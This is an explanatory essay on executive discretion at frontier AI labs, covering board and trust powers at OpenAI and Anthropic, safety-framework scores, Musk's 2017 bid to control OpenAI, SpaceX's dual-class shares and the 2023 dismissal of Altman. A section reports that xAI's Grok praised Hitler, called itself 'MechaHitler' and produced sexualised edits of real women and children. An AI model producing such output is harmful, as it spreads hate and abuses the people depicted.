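# The case for concentrated executive discretion at frontier AI labs

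## Who decides at a frontier AI lab, and the argument for one decision-maker

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the best-known examples; others are Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Like most companies, they have chief executives, directors and shareholders. OpenAI also answers to a nonprofit foundation and Anthropic to a trust, each of which exists to hold the company to a public mission.

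Executive discretion is the power of a chief executive, or of a small leadership group, to decide without anyone else's consent. Some people argue that at a company building the most capable AI, one leader, or a few who trust each other, should have a good deal of discretion to act quickly and in secret, because boards and trusts can be incompetent, captured or destabilizing. Others reply that unchecked discretion is most dangerous when the stakes are highest. The two sides disagree about whether anyone else should hold a binding check, meaning a power to block, reverse or punish a decision. A right to be informed or consulted is weaker. For example, trustees who receive a report have a binding check only if they can also dismiss directors who ignore it.

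### The decisions at issue

Five kinds of decision matter here. The company decides whether to start a training run and how large to make it. It decides on internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company before or without releasing it publicly. It decides whether to release the model to customers. It may have to halt a running model by shutting it down or cutting off access. It also decides what to disclose to governments, other companies and the public about a dangerous capability or an accident.

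The effect of delay depends on the decision. Stopping a model, revoking access or postponing a training run is a protective action, one that reduces exposure to harm, and an overseer who delays it prolongs the danger. A release or a larger training run is an expansive action, one that increases capability, access or power. Delaying it usually means losing money and perhaps a lead over competitors. Some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded or a secret that it has published.

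### What each body can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors manages the company or directs its management, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The chief executive has no independent grant of power. Officers get their titles and duties from the bylaws or a board resolution, and the board can normally take back powers it has delegated. In practice, the board meets only occasionally, so the chief executive, who is there every day, makes the decisions that haven't been reserved for the directors.

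Directors in turn depend on whoever elects them. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason, but if a particular class of stock elects a director, only that class can do so. At an ordinary startup, venture capital firms often hold those votes. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how such investors take board seats to reduce their risk and then use the seats to hire and fire senior management. These investors are a real check on a chief executive, but they mostly want growth.

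A controlling shareholder is someone who can decide who sits on the board. Delaware's definition covers anyone who has a majority of the votes, a contractual right to choose most of the directors, or at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to have the same power in effect. Dual-class shares, which give insiders more votes than their economic stake would, let founders keep this position after selling most of the company. Anthropic's founders hold a bare majority of votes on general matters. A chief executive who is also the controlling shareholder can choose the directors who are supposed to supervise the company's management.

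Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who own no company stock and elect a majority of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a stated purpose and not for the benefit of particular people. At its founding, the Trust was to choose one of five directors, and later a majority, and to receive advance notice of certain key actions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the trustees could appoint and remove four of seven directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let them request outside review of its risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. None of these powers lets the trustees stop a particular release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that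 he had seen no explicit mandate that such a decision go even to the board.

OpenAI's arrangement applies more directly to individual decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the basis of its approach. The final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or to someone he designates. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above him. OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were settled. A memorandum with California's attorney general that October made explicit that the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director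 of the commercial company. On paper, OpenAI therefore has a binding check on release, but the check works only if the committee's members know enough to use it and are willing to do so.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty mostly does not constrain the executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the public, so a member of the public cannot sue. Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that directors of such a company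 need not maximize shareholder value even when approving a change of control, according to the law firm memorandum *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). Public benefit status protects directors about equally well whether or not they put safety ahead of profit.

### What the companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first posted December 2025, later revised) provides the fullest evidence on how these powers work across the industry. It scores 12 companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. Each framework is scored from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median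 was 18%. On governance alone, the median was 20%, with Anthropic at 49%, OpenAI at 35%, xAI at 16% and Google DeepMind at 12%.

The governance criteria distinguish whether a company has said who decides from whether anyone can contradict that person.

| What the researchers looked for | Best score | Weakest scores |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for go/no-go decisions on development and release | 75% (six companies) | xAI and Cohere, 10% |
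| A board committee overseeing risk | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | 9 of 12 companies at 10% or below |
| An oversight body outside the board | 75% (Anthropic) | 10 of 12 at 0% |
| An executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 of 12 at 0% |
| Internal audit of risk management | 50% (Microsoft) | 7 of 12 at 0% |

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on the procedure, the strongest result in decision-making. But the chief executive usually makes the final decision. OpenAI's framework made leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and allowed it to act without the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, while the board and the trust received the reports. Stelling and colleagues conclude that in most cases chief executives keep substantial discretion over go/no-go decisions,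 without enough challenge from the board. OpenAI scored high for its board committee because the committee has a rare written power to reverse management's decisions. No company scored above 50% on a commitment to stop development if its safeguards fell short.

These scores rate written policies, so a company could score badly despite good practices, or score well while breaking every promise in its policy. The researchers also deliberately used a demanding standard for a young field, and they scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. Still, the documents matter a lot in determining who can block a decision, because an overseer whose power isn't written down will have trouble using it against a chief executive who disagrees.

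### The case for one decision-maker

The classic argument for leaving the decision with one person is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70* (1788), written to persuade New Yorkers to accept a constitution with a single president. Some of his opponents preferred several executives of equal rank, or one who needed a council's agreement. Hamilton answered that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" are far more characteristic of one man than of any larger group. The modern case for discretion at AI labs makes four claims, three of which are recognizably Hamilton's.

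The argument from speed is that a company that has to assemble and persuade its directors will respond late when a competitor releases a model or a government sets a deadline. But Delaware law lets directors act quickly. They can meet by telephone, act without a meeting if every one of them consents in writing or electronically, and delegate most of their authority to a committee of one. The delay comes from getting an overseer to understand the question, so the argument is strongest when the matter is technical and new to the overseer, and much weaker when a director has followed it for weeks. Hamilton himself limited the argument to execution. In a legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement there makes people think. Shutting down a misbehaving model is execution in his sense, but setting the rule for when models must be shut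 down looks much more like legislation, and at many labs the same people do both.

Some decisions need to be kept secret even when they aren't urgent. If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals and banks rely on, each additional person who knows about it could leak it before it is repaired. That is a good reason not to tell the public, and possibly most of the staff, but a weaker reason not to tell two directors with the right security clearance. The same secrecy would also hide an embarrassing mistake.

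In a crisis that no one planned for, someone has to give orders that others will follow without debating them first. Hamilton feared that divided executives would obstruct the most important measures "in the most critical emergencies of the state", and he recalled that Rome had repeatedly turned to a dictator with absolute power. He did not mention that a dictator's term traditionally ended after six months. Emergency power of that kind is compatible with a strict accounting afterwards, which is also a binding check, though it comes after the decisions have been made.

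The last claim is that a check is only as good as the people who exercise it. Overseers may be incompetent. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly all the staff signed a letter calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", though the signatories had their own interest in the outcome. Overseers may also be captured, meaning that they depend on those they oversee or have come to share their interests. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Even directors with no such ties may be unable to use their power. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments in the Law* attributes Altman's return to Microsoft, which was both investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI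 could not replace.

Overseers may also do too much. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) study "mission guardians", self-appointed overseers who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. They know of only three companies that have had mission guardians with such a sharp built-in conflict: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's license. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed. During the dispute, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and its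 chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the failed dismissal of Altman, where the board put investors at risk and ended up with less influence over safety than before.

Three companies is a small sample, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. More importantly, evidence against guardians is not evidence for an unsupervised chief executive. As a safeguard, Fried and Reiter discuss a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of shareholders dismiss the guardians. This makes the guardians answerable to investors but doesn't settle how free the chief executive should be. Fan and Nguyen look at much the same record and propose a law requiring every AI startup to have a safety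 committee on its board. A captured board already leaves the chief executive with discretion, so capture is a reason to worry about that discretion.

Another of Hamilton's arguments, about accountability, is probably the best one available to this side. Power shared among several people "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility", because each can say that the others overruled him, and the public never learns whom to blame. A single executive will be "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected". But accountability also requires somebody who can act on the blame. Hamilton's president faced election every four years and could be removed by impeachment. Nobody could remove the British king, and Hamilton wrote that nothing could be wiser there than to give the king a council answerable to the nation for its advice. His essay therefore better supports a chief executive who can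 be removed than a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

Hamilton's argument does not support trusting a small united group. He thought a handful of people whom "an artful leader" could easily unite were more dangerous than one person, because they pool their influence and share the blame. He had in mind councils of six to twelve, which is about the size of a founding team or a board.

### The reply

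The opposing argument can grant all four claims some weight. In general form it runs as follows.

1. Control over a more capable model is worth more to whoever has it, so the reward for abusing that control grows.
2. A mistake with a more capable model does more damage.
3. The damage becomes harder to reverse.
4. Outsiders see less of what is happening, because more of the important work takes place inside the company and more of it is secret.
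5. One person's discretion is tolerable only if abuses and mistakes are small, or reversible, or likely to come to someone's notice in time.
6. So discretion becomes less tolerable as the stakes rise.

The premises about damage and reversal have the most support. Stelling and colleagues point out that the aviation and nuclear industries learned safety gradually from accidents, and that a global or permanent harm rules out learning this way. Disclosure law supports the premise about scrutiny. Aprill says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. A stock market listing or a new transparency law could require more disclosure, so this premise describes a tendency that governments can change. The premise about abuse is the most speculative, because it depends partly on what an executive could do with AI systems in place of employees who might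 refuse an order.

A defender of discretion can fairly answer that delay also does more harm as the stakes rise. If a model is causing serious harm, that harm continues while the lab looks for a quorum. Fried and Reiter also expect companies without guardians to seize whatever opportunities a guarded company gives up, so a check at one lab may do little to protect the public. The case for checks also assumes that overseers are at least somewhat better than none. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA, in a paper whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, concedes that governance structures cannot prevent failure but argues that they can still make it visible and costly. That would be enough for decisions that someone can correct later, but the failure of an irreversible decision would become visible too late to fix.

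Whether either argument holds depends on facts that differ from one decision to the next: who actually decided, regardless of the bylaws; how quickly the decision had to be made, and how quickly it was made; how much delay, leaking or expense a check would have caused; and whether anyone could have undone the decision afterwards.

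## Musk's bid to control OpenAI in 2017 and his control of xAI and SpaceX

In the second half of 2017, the founders of OpenAI argued about whether one of them, Elon Musk, should control the company that they hoped would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They were choosing a structure before anyone held that control, and they gave their reasons in emails. OpenAI (2024) published many of these emails while Musk was suing it, with commentary hostile to him. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* adds exhibits from the lawsuit that OpenAI left out of its account.

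### The control Musk asked for

Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, largely because he feared that Google's DeepMind would get to AGI first. In April 2016 he wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why the founders had created OpenAI. Sam Altman's original plan included a bylaw that would have barred anyone from releasing technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent.

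Donations couldn't pay for what the researchers wanted to do. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI had to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that hardware spending would then have to rise exponentially every year. The founders agreed they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others this was the "triggering event" for the next step.

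The negotiations lasted about six weeks. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own most of the equity. On 4 September, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, exchanged messages in which one of them described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of 50 to 60%. (OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis, the archive to Brockman.) According to OpenAI, Musk said he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

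On 13 September Musk proposed a seven-seat board on which he would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats between them. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", he wrote, "but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 people as investors and independent directors joined, or to 16 if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world. With 16 people, his four seats would be a quarter of the total, which he called his minimum comfort level. He thought the founders should probably lose if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them.

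Musk's control would have been temporary only if he kept consenting to the dilution he had promised. In the same email, he proposed that nobody could join the board or be removed from it unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore have rejected a candidate, and Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. He added that he was very tired and that the terms seemed approximately right, so lawyers might well have changed them later.

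### What Sutskever and Brockman objected to

The two had already raised the question of how long Musk would keep control in August. Zilis's notes of their conversation list "an ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI" as apparently the one thing they would not negotiate. They could accept Musk's control for two or three years if the agreement guaranteed that power would be spread out afterwards, whatever happened to the three other founders. They also wondered about a provision for overruling him if everyone else disagreed. They wanted his control to match the time he put in, because they feared that someone who was rarely there would not know enough to decide correctly. Musk replied to Zilis seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start their own company. Her notes covered seven topics, including equity and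 his working hours, so his reply doesn't show which one annoyed him.

On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. The two had nearly made their final commitment the day before, but then decided that this was a mistake. They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that control mattered a great deal to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the role. They argued that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if they could design one that ruled this out.

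Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that this power would shrink once a company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter much more than any individual. This seems to me the best argument in the exchange, because it applies to any AI lab that relies on its staff to restrain the chief executive.

They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the point about control, and that Altman had stood his ground on it when they were ready to ignore it. But they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment, because they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

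Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, and wrote, "Discussions are over". OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being. In early 2018 Musk argued that it was heading for certain failure against Google. He endorsed a suggestion by Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla for funding. The others declined, and Musk left the board that February.

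The decision did not have to be made within hours or days. By refusing Musk, OpenAI lost its largest donor and spent another year looking for money, until it set up its own for-profit arm in 2019 and Microsoft invested the first billion dollars. OpenAI could recover from that setback, but if the founders had accepted Musk's terms, they could have regained control only with his agreement.

### What the trial added

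Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. By then Musk owned a competitor and Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, so both sides had reasons to recall the events of 2017 in their own favor.

Musk told the jury that initial control made sense because he was "providing almost all the money", and that he would have lost it as other investors came in (Bloomberg, *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*, 2026). Altman testified that Musk had been unwilling to put this limit in a contract. When the co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Altman said, Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Altman also said that Musk first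 asked for 90% of the equity, according to DW. Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a meeting after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said (TechCentral.ie, *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial*, 2026).

Altman's claim about the contract matters most, because a written limit would have answered much of Sutskever and Brockman's objection. It is also the claim the emails support least directly. They show Musk promising dilution and proposing a rule that would have let him prevent it, but they don't show him refusing to sign anything.

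On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, or whether Musk would have been a good person to control the company.

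### What Musk obtained at SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a for-profit company. It bought X, his social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes all three as businesses under common control. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Musk holds about 42% of SpaceX's cash-flow rights, the claim on its profits, and more than 80% of its votes, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026).

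The gap comes from dual-class shares. Members of the public buy Class A shares with one vote each, while Musk and a few other insiders hold Class B shares with ten. If one person owns a fraction *f* of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, that person's share of the votes is

10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*).

With *f* at 42%, this gives 88%. The real distribution is more complicated, because Musk also owns some Class A shares and other insiders own some Class B. By the same formula, a majority requires a stake of just over one-eleventh, or about 9%, so an owner with 42% could sell more than three-quarters of that stake and still outvote everyone else combined.

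SpaceX added protections that don't depend on this arithmetic. Shortly before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors asked Musk and his board to reconsider them in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Their extra votes have no expiry date. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must own at least 3% of it, or about $53 billion worth of stock at the listing valuation. By comparison, shareholders of a listed Delaware benefit corporation need only $2 million worth to sue over its public purpose.

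SpaceX's directors can still ask questions, vote against a proposal, or resign and explain why in public. They may be able to delay actions that legally need their approval. But they can't dismiss the chief executive. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, described that decision as one normally left to the board, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Musk can also replace most of the directors who disagree with him. The directors therefore have a right to be consulted but very little binding power over him.

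Musk has much more control of SpaceX than he had described as necessary. In early 2024 he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, the same fraction as in his 2017 email. Westfield's *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) quotes his explanation that this was "not so much that I can't be overturned". At SpaceX, other shareholders have no way to overturn him. This makes Sutskever and Brockman's worry that he would keep control of OpenAI despite his stated intentions look more reasonable, though a founder who keeps control of a company he built from the start hasn't broken a promise to anyone.

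Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel also argue in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) that an investor may believe Musk knows best how to make SpaceX valuable without believing anything about how he will divide that value between himself and others. Similarly, the leader of an AI lab can be right about how to build a powerful model, and even about how to make it safe, and still use it mainly for his own purposes.

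Mark Zuckerberg has a similar position at Meta, where he owns about 13% of the company and controls about 60% of the votes. Meta's high-vote shares also carry ten votes each, and the formula above gives almost exactly that share of the votes. The main difference from SpaceX is that Zuckerberg's control depends on his share of the votes, so he would lose it if he sold enough shares. While he keeps them, his directors, much like Musk's, can advise him against releasing a model, but if he insists, they need his votes to stay on the board.

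### The Grok failures

Grok, xAI's chatbot, also answers users publicly on X. It failed badly in July 2025 and again in January 2026, when Musk controlled xAI but SpaceX had not yet bought it.

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was repeating the views of the mainstream media, and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. xAI's published instructions for Grok soon included a line telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies to users. The same day, xAI began deleting the posts, removed the line and suspended Grok's text replies. xAI apologized on 12 July and said that a faulty update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Musk had publicly asked for a change of direction, but xAI never named the person who approved the update,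 and there is no public evidence that Musk saw it beforehand.

The second failure lasted much longer. From late December 2025, users got Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Musk posted laughing emojis in response to some edited pictures of famous people. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. X said only after these actions that it would stop all users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok to put real people in revealing clothing.

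In January, the harm was obvious, the fix was to switch off a feature, and Musk could order xAI to do it without waiting for a vote. If concentrated authority reliably produced fast protective action, the fix should have come quickly, but it took about three weeks and pressure from several governments. The July correction was fast because the public could see the failure within hours, and because Nazi slogans had no commercial value to weigh against stopping them. Outsiders would not have the same chance to notice a failure in a model used only inside the company.

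Two incidents at one company are weak evidence about founders in general, and companies with more conventional boards have released harmful products too. But these failures illustrate that the authority to act at once is useful only if the person who has it wants to act, a condition that the argument from speed tends to leave out.

### Whether one person would stop

Some defenders of individual control think the person in charge would want to stop if a model were about to kill everyone, since Musk and Zuckerberg presumably don't want to die. A person with full control could stop, while a bureaucracy might continue because no individual in it felt able to change its course.

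Critics usually reply that individual control widens the range of outcomes. One leader may be unusually cautious and the next unusually reckless, while a committee tends to pull its members toward the middle. Defenders can accept this, but they say a wide range is an advantage if the default path leads to disaster, because at least some leaders might depart from that path.

Whether that works depends on an asymmetry. A lab can make a dangerous advance alone, but it can't make its competitors stop. Suppose there are five labs, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of having a leader reckless enough to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the odds were the same for an exceptionally cautious leader, one who decided to stop would still leave the other labs running. A cautious leader could do more good, though, with a long lead over competitors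 or by persuading a government to act.

The emails also weaken the idea that fear of death makes a leader stop. Musk was frightened, writing in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. He concluded that OpenAI should spend more and move faster, and by January 2018 he was calling for "immediate and dramatic action". A leader who believes a competitor is more dangerous than he is can race because he wants to survive. Brockman replied that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", but he was also asking for a major expansion.

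The labs' governance scores also do not line up neatly with how concentrated control is at each lab. Stelling and colleagues scored xAI well below Anthropic and OpenAI, but they scored Google DeepMind, which belongs to a large and bureaucratic company, lower still.

### What research on founders and their votes can tell us

Research on ordinary companies gives some support to the idea that powerful leaders widen the range of outcomes. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira studied several hundred large American companies in the 1990s. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he or she had founded the company, also held the other top titles, or was the only insider on the board. Stock returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives. It's hard to rule out that volatile businesses attract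 or keep such people, but the result is what one would expect if fewer colleagues could moderate an extreme decision, good or bad.

Research on dual-class shares usually addresses a different question, whether shareholders gain or lose. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 had outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points three years after listing, while single-class ones had trailed by 2.4 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

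The extra votes may explain little of that large difference, because founders with the best prospects are also the ones who can persuade investors to accept shares with fewer votes. Adams and Ferreira built a database of American listings from 2000 to 2025, with 3,290 operating companies in the core sample, and found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others. They conclude that research still hasn't established whether the dual-class structure raises or lowers a company's value.

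They also discuss a theoretical reason why separating votes from profits might make it easier to replace a founder. Someone who wants to take over an ordinary company has to buy a large block of shares from an owner who knows more about their value and may hold out for too high a price. If a small block carries most of the votes, the buyer spends less and there is less to bargain over. The argument seems weaker at SpaceX, where Class B shares lose their extra votes when their owner transfers them, so a buyer could not simply purchase Musk's control.

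Any benefit also seems to fade. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, first circulated in 2018. The dual-class companies were worth more when they listed, but on average the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. A founder's judgment may suit a company's early products much better than its later ones. The finding is the main empirical argument for a sunset, which ends the dual-class structure after a set period. The Council of Institutional Investors wants a sunset after seven years unless each class of shareholders votes to extend.

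Stock returns are weak evidence about safety because they measure what happens to shareholders, who keep the profits from a risky release but bear only part of the harm. A founder could produce excellent returns for a decade by running a small risk of catastrophe each year, and he would look like a success in all of these studies until the catastrophe happened. The 2005 finding is more relevant because it concerns how much one person's judgment can move a company, and it doesn't depend on the share price capturing everything that matters. Even so, those companies could fail without bringing down anyone else, and investors could spread their money across hundreds of them, whereas the public can't spread its risk that way across a handful of AI labs.

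## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023

Unlike directors at SpaceX and Meta, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the person who ran the company, and on Friday 17 November 2023 four of them dismissed Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again and three of the four were leaving the board. Supporters of executive discretion can cite the episode as a case of overseers nearly wrecking a company, while critics can cite it as a case of a chief executive nobody could remove. Which reading is better depends on why the board's decision was reversed.

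### The board's power and its preparation

OpenAI had raised money since 2019 through a for-profit subsidiary, but the directors of the original nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter find that these directors apparently had no obligation except to the nonprofit's mission of building safe AGI that benefits everyone. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their returns at up to 100 times the investment. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board.

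The directors had legal grounds to dismiss Altman. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson (2024) explain in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* that serious doubts about a chief executive's candor can justify dismissing him.

The board had six members that November. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the board hadn't replaced them, so Sutskever's vote gave the outsiders a majority.

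Toner testified in 2026 that one starting point for Altman's removal was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). By then, Sutskever testified, he had spent about a year collecting evidence that Altman was dishonest, and had talked "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about removing Altman (The Star, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*). CTech reports that he put his concerns into a 52-page document at the board's request.

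The directors therefore had a file of allegations against Altman. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said they had told hardly anyone except their lawyers what they were planning, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. They had not put the allegations to him, consulted Microsoft or chosen a permanent successor.

### Five days in November

At noon on Friday, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman wasn't on the call. The directors immediately published a statement saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, which had learned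 of the dismissal only minutes before the public did, said that it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati.

Microsoft was privately pressing for Altman's return. By Saturday, other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, were doing the same, and OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but a disastrous thing to say to people whose jobs and savings were in the company.

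McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The four directors told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, together with colleagues from OpenAI.

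On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The board gave in on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Microsoft received the right to send an observer to board meetings, which it later gave up because of antitrust concerns.

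Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI in 2024 and founded competing companies. That year OpenAI closed the two teams most concerned with the long-term dangers of AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on one of them, testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

### Why the directors did it

Early news reports mostly described a fight over safety between cautious directors and a chief executive in a hurry to sell products. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper of hers that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently at least part of the motive, though they allow that the directors may just not have liked Altman.

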